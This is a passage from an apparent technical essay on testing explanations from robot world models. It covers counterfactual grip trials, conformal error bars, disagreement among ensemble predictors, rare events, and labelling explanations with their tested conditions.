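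Even a perfect result from this test is only an average. Suppose the true success rates are 90% for the body grip and 60% for the handle. The handle fails on 40% of attempts, and the body grip fails on only 10%, so the attempts on which the body grip works and the handle would fail make up 30–40% of the total. That is 33–44% of the attempts on which the body grip works. On a typical successful attempt with the body grip, the statement "by the handle, it would drop the cup" is therefore more likely false than true, even though the body grip is much better.

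### Going back to before the mistake

Suppose the gripper drops the cup and someone asks whether the handle would have worked on that attempt. A world model can exactly restore the moment before the mistake. Luo and colleagues' system restores a moment from a real attempt, tries other actions in the world model, and trains the policy on the comparison. In one game of curling, the robot's real push brought a stone into the target area, while a gentler push in the model left it short. But the gentler push's result is only the model's prediction, and, as they point out, a physical environment generally can't return to an identical state.

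A person can put a cup and a robot arm back almost where they were, as the operators did when they recorded failures for *WALL-SS*. But the cup may be a millimetre to the left and have less water on its surface, and the arm's motor may be warmer.

The engineer can repeat the original body grip as a control, to test whether the cause of the original drop is still present after a reset. After each reset, the engineer tosses a coin to choose between the body grip and the handle, until each has had about ten attempts. If the body grip drops the cup nine times out of ten, the cause, perhaps a greasy patch, is probably still present, and the handle attempts are good evidence of how the handle would have done in the original attempt. If the body grip drops the cup only twice, the cause has probably gone, and the handle attempts show only how well that grip usually works.

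*Counterfactual World Models* proved that separate trials can't settle such a question without an assumption about the mechanism. The simplest assumption is that hidden conditions affect both actions equally. This is unlikely to hold for a cup, because grease on its body affects only one of the two grips.

### Error bars for a single forecast

An explanation would be more useful if the forecast came with an error bar. Conformal prediction, a method that sets error bars from past errors, can provide one for the cup's margin:

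1. Collect K runs and record how far the margin fell short of the prediction in each.
2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. For 90% confidence, take the one at position 0.9 × (K + 1), rounded up. With 99 runs, this is the 90th.
3. Subtract it from the new prediction.

If the predicted margin is 3 cm and the error bound from step 2 is 2 cm, the real margin will be at least 1 cm with a probability of at least 90%, so the prediction that the gripper will hold the cup passes. If the error bound is 4 cm, the real margin could be negative, and the engineer can't guarantee that the gripper will hold the cup. An error bound with 95% confidence needs at least 19 runs.

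The guarantee holds only if the new attempt comes from the same conditions as the runs in step 1. It also holds on average over all cups, so if greasy cups are rare, the bar can fail for most of them.

Real runs are expensive, so Zhao and colleagues use simulated runs in step 1 and widen the error bar. The engineer must supply an upper limit ε on the difference between simulated and real runs. If total variation measures this difference, their formula replaces 0.9 in step 2 with 0.9 + ε. When ε is 5%, the engineer takes roughly the 95th percentile of the errors. When ε is 10% or more, no finite error bar gives 90% confidence. A simulator that may be wrong by 1% at each step can exceed 10% after 11 steps, so the method is hard to use for long forecasts. The engineer could instead supply a limit on the difference in the margin alone, which may be much smaller.

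Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to groups of robots in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*. They acknowledge that ε is often not known exactly, in which case the engineer chooses it as a safety margin. Both papers report tests in simulators, on a robot arm and on a swarm of drones, so it is still unclear how large ε would have to be for a real robot.

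### Warnings from models that disagree

Engineers can also get a warning without a real trial by comparing several models' predictions for the same action. If four predict that the gripper will hold the cup and one predicts a slip, the explanation is worth testing on the real gripper.

Singh examined this kind of warning in a world model for a four-legged robot, in which five predictors forecast the robot's movements and their disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Across 20 stretches of recorded walking, disagreement had a correlation of 0.61 with the actual error. Controlling for how far ahead the forecast reached barely changed the correlation (0.60), but also controlling for the stretch lowered it to 0.42. Part of the overall correlation therefore arises because the predictors disagree more on stretches that are harder to forecast. This makes disagreement more useful for identifying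 which long forecasts to doubt than for identifying which moments within a forecast are wrong.

The size of the disagreement was a much worse guide to the error than its ranking. If the disagreement were a correct standard deviation, about 68% of errors would be smaller than it, but over forecasts of 100 steps, or 2 seconds, only 4.6% were. One reason is that the released program feeds the average of the five forecasts back to all five predictors at every step, so the forecasts can't drift apart. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own forecast, the share rose to 33%.

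The five also share most of their network, so they can all make the same mistake. Separately trained networks did better, but their error estimates were still too low. In the cup example, if every model learned from demonstrations in which closing the gripper lifts the object, all of them may predict success for a grip that misses. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the grip will work.

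Singh also tried to correct the size of the disagreement by multiplying it by a different factor for each forecast length. On the released model, this brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68%, but large errors remained too common. On recordings that a model had not seen in training, the correction worked in only 72 of 180 tests. These results cover one robot and one way of walking. The recordings seem to come from a simulator, so the results don't show whether disagreement would reveal a difference between a simulated floor and a real one.

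Disagreement is still useful for deciding which explanations to test first. But Badithela and colleagues' formula assumes that trials are chosen at random, so an engineer who tests only the most doubtful explanations can't use those results in it. It makes sense to pick some trials by disagreement and a separate set at random.

### What no trial can settle

Some actions are too dangerous to try. Suppose the explanation is that a robot moves slowly because it would otherwise spill hot soup on a child. Engineers won't test this by randomly choosing between slow and fast movement near a real child. They can use cold water and a dummy instead, much as Fremont and colleagues used a dummy for their pedestrian. This would show them whether the robot spills when it moves faster, but not how a child would move.

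Rare events take too many trials to measure directly. To show with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in 10,000 attempts, an engineer would need almost 30,000 attempts in which it never happens. Measuring its causes, such as how a gripper's hold weakens as its pads wear, may be more practical, but estimating the event's frequency from them again depends on a model.

Real-world trials also can't show what the agent expects, but for a different reason. Suppose the gripper holds the cup in all 59 trials. The robot may have learned to expect this, or it may prefer the body grip because the cups in its training simulator had no handles. In either case, it would act the same way and get the same results. Evidence about the expectation has to come from the agent, through its learned values, a record kept during training, or tests like those of FAX.

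### Repairing the simulator or labelling the explanation

When a check fails, engineers can correct the simulator or state where the explanation holds. Luo and colleagues kept updating their world model with recordings of the robot's real attempts. In replays of 64 curling episodes, the average colour error fell from 19.52 to 12.96, and it fell in every episode. The update data included these episodes, so the improvement on new ones may be smaller. Tests on the real robot are better evidence. After training with the updated model, it threw a ball into a bucket in 40% of attempts, compared with 26.67% when the model stayed fixed.

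After repairing the simulator, the engineer has to repeat the earlier checks on fresh runs, because the old results don't apply to the new version. Unless the robot also learns from the repaired simulator, explanations from it may no longer give the robot's reasons, as with the robot that took the ramp. The engineer should therefore keep the old version to explain why the robot acts as it does, and use the new one to predict what will happen.

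A label is quicker, and it is the only honest option for anything untested. It should give the conditions and the results, for example: "The gripper held dry ceramic cups on this table within four seconds in 51 of 60 attempts (95% interval: 73–93%). The body grip did better than the handle grip by 5 to 55 percentage points. Nobody has tested wet cups. Nobody knows how the handle grip would have turned out on this attempt." The label also needs an expiry date, because the gripper's pads wear down and someone may buy new cups.

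I would label every explanation that people act on, and first fix the simulator errors that make the worse of two actions look better. Errors that don't change which action looks better can be fixed later, as long as the label gives the real success rate.
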